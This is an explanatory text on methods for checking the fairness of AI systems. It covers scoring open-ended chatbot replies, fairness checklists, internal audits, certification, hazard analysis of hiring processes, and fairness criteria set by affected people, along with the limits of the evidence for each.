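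### When the output is open-ended text

A fairness toolkit works reasonably well for a CV screener, because every applicant gets a yes or a no, but it works badly for a chatbot. A request for help with a covering letter could have thousands of acceptable replies, so there is no single correct answer to compare the chatbot's reply with. The developer also may not know which demographic group the user belongs to.

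Developers can instead use another model to score each reply, for example for toxicity, and compare the averages, but the result then depends on the scoring model. Suppose a chatbot replies to 1,000 speakers of African American English and 1,000 speakers of white-aligned English, each in the user's own variety, and every reply is harmless. If the scoring model had the same error rates as one of the classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained, it would flag 260 replies to speakers of African American English and 45 of the others. The developer might conclude that the chatbot was rude to speakers of African American English and train it to avoid their dialect, which would close the measured gap even though the replies were harmless to begin with.

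A polite reply can also be worse than the one another person gets. A chatbot might write one applicant a detailed letter about her achievements and another a vague one about her friendly personality, and a toxicity score would not show the difference. Freiberger and Buchmann (2024), in *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, point out that current fairness audits check outputs against mathematical definitions but don't assess them qualitatively. For open-ended text, people, including speakers of the dialects concerned, probably have to read a sample of replies to matched requests. Where the text leads to a decision, as when a recruiter reads a model's summary of a CV, a team can apply the toolkit to the decision.

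### Checklists and internal audits

A checklist can cover decisions that no toolkit measures. Madaio and colleagues designed one with 48 practitioners for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). The checklist applies from the first idea for a product until after launch. Early on, the team lists who will use the system, who else it will affect and how each group might benefit. Later, the team tests a prototype with varied users and breaks down the results by group, even if the system has already met its fairness criteria. If the team can't remove a harm, it must record why and consider abandoning the product.

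Teams can't act on items this general without making them more specific. For a CV parser, "desired quantities and characteristics" of data might have to become "at least 300 CVs with degrees from 30 countries". Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt the checklist to their own products, which included machine translation and text prediction. Adapting it took a lot of planning and persuasion, which colleagues and employers undervalued. The process could help a team agree on goals and a common vocabulary, but it led to tensions over who owned it.

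Only three of the 13 had used this checklist before. The researchers all worked at Microsoft at the time and had helped to design the checklist. The study is good evidence about the work a checklist creates, but it did not measure whether any product became fairer.

An internal audit gives the checking to people outside the product team. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji and colleagues divide it into five stages, which would work like this for the CV parser:

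1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the parser is for and what harm it could do, such as losing foreign degrees.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part, who uses the output and who is affected.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the datasheets, model cards and checklists. A missing document is itself a finding.
4. **Testing.** They run the CVs that seem most likely to cause trouble.
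5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles, and agree on a plan to reduce the risks.

Internal auditors can inspect training data and code before launch, which outsiders rarely can. But they work for the company, which can ignore their report or keep it secret. The report therefore needs to go to someone who can delay the product. Raji and colleagues illustrated their method with a hypothetical company, so their paper explains how to conduct an audit but doesn't show what happens to disparities afterwards.

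### Certification

A certificate could spare a small employer from reading any of these documents. Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 experts, 12 of them from industry, about what an auditor should check before certifying a language system. They grouped the answers into six criteria with 18 subdivisions, covering the certification process, governance, data, project planning, modelling and evaluation, and operation after launch. Some interviewees wanted companies to disclose their definition of fairness, the data they used and what they had tested.

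The experts disagreed about what to certify. Three suggested certifying individuals instead of processes. Four worried that certification could put small companies at a disadvantage. Another described fairness as a matter of degree, which is hard to express in a certificate that a product either has or lacks.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Freiberger and Buchmann use a definition of third-party auditors as people with no contract with the organisation they audit. But someone has to pay the auditors, most obviously the company that wants the certificate, and that company might prefer a lenient auditor. Like any test of a single component, a certificate could also miss problems that arise between components, or become outdated when the system is next updated. The study proposed criteria but did not certify any system, so it offers no evidence that certification can overcome these problems.

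### Hazard analysis in two organisations

Toolkits test a model, but unfairness in hiring can start before an applicant reaches the software. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that safety engineers use to anticipate accidents. Analysts draw the whole process as a diagram, look for points where unfairness could arise, rate how serious and how likely each hazard is, and propose a safeguard.

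They applied the method to hiring and found 15 hazards at a machinery company and 14 at a public university. Many had nothing to do with AI, such as a job description written to suit a favoured candidate. Others were new, such as the possibility that, if the university used a language model to generate interview questions, candidates who had practised with the same model might find them more familiar.

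Two analysts examined each process separately, then combined their lists. At the company they found nine and 13 hazards, with seven in common. At the university they found nine and 11, with six in common. Ecologists have a simple way to estimate a total from two overlapping counts:

Estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in common

This gives about 17 hazards for each organisation, so the pair may have missed two or three in each. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes every hazard is equally easy to notice. The university's managers named another hazard, informal staffing arrangements outside the official process.

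Staff thought most of the hazards were realistic and most of the safeguards feasible, but they did not always accept both a hazard and its safeguard. The company's representative called the danger that CV layout might sway reviewers "super realistic" but rejected a standard application form because it would clash with the company's personal approach to candidates. At the university, managers rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, since one of them already oversaw it for professorships. They liked having committee members record their own views before a discussion, so that quieter people would have some influence.

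These reactions come from one person at the company and two at the university. They show that outsiders need local knowledge to propose workable safeguards. The study did not check whether either organisation later adopted the proposed safeguards or whether its hiring became fairer.

### Letting affected people choose the criteria

In all these methods, experts or staff usually decide what counts as unfair. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI to set fairness criteria for a model that predicts whether someone is a good credit risk. Each person described fairness in their own words, then used a prototype program, with a researcher's help, to turn the description into a test.

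One participant wanted to know how often the model approved people who deserved credit, were foreign workers and had been late with past payments:

P(predicted good | actually good, foreign worker, late payments in the past)

An expert who compared men with women, or foreign workers with everyone else, would not have calculated this. The program also allowed rules about how the model reaches a decision, such as a rule that gender must have no influence or that credit history must count for more than foreign-worker status.

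Such specific tests need a lot of data. The researchers set aside 200 of 1,000 records for testing, and few of the people in them are likely to meet all three conditions. A rule against using gender is also easier to apply to a table of financial records than to a CV, where other words reveal it.

The participants produced a varied set of criteria, which is good evidence that people without technical training can write them with help. But no lender was involved, so nobody had to use the criteria. If a lender invited applicants to set tests and then ignored the results, it would be consulting them in much the way that Sloane and colleagues criticise.

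### When does a procedure change a decision?

One practitioner told Balayn and colleagues that fairness at many companies is "just a small checkbox". The criticism is justified when a manager checks only whether a team has completed the form, because the team can then finish its model card, run every measure in the toolkit and launch the product unchanged.

Some procedures have led people to act differently, though the evidence is mostly self-reported. For example, practitioners reported changes after reading Nahar and colleagues' stories. The stories probably had more effect than a general warning about bias would have, because they concerned the practitioners' own products. The rejected application form also shows that a procedure needs to fit the people who will use it.

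People also need to understand the procedure and have the means to act on what it finds. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, advice reduced bias only among engineers who understood it, while better data helped even without advice. A speech team whose audit finds a high error rate for one dialect therefore needs a budget for new recordings of that dialect more than another reminder about bias.

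The result must also reach someone with the authority to delay the launch before it happens. Suppose a vendor decides in advance to hold back its CV parser if the parser leaves the degree field blank for more than 2% of foreign degrees. An engineer tests 300 CVs with foreign degrees and finds 24 blanks, or 8%. Her manager has to delay the release or explain in writing why not. If the vendor had required only a completed test report, the engineer could have filed the same result and the release could have gone ahead without anyone having to justify it.

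Companies could test whether these conditions are enough. Berman and colleagues recommend learning from education, where researchers have developed standards for testing whether a new curriculum works. A company with 40 product teams could choose 20 at random to use a checklist, then compare the gaps between groups in their products with those in the other 20 teams' products a year later. Some of the other teams might hear about the checklist and copy it, and products differ so much that a small effect would be hard to detect. Even so, the comparison would be better evidence about fairness than another survey of whether the teams found the checklist useful.
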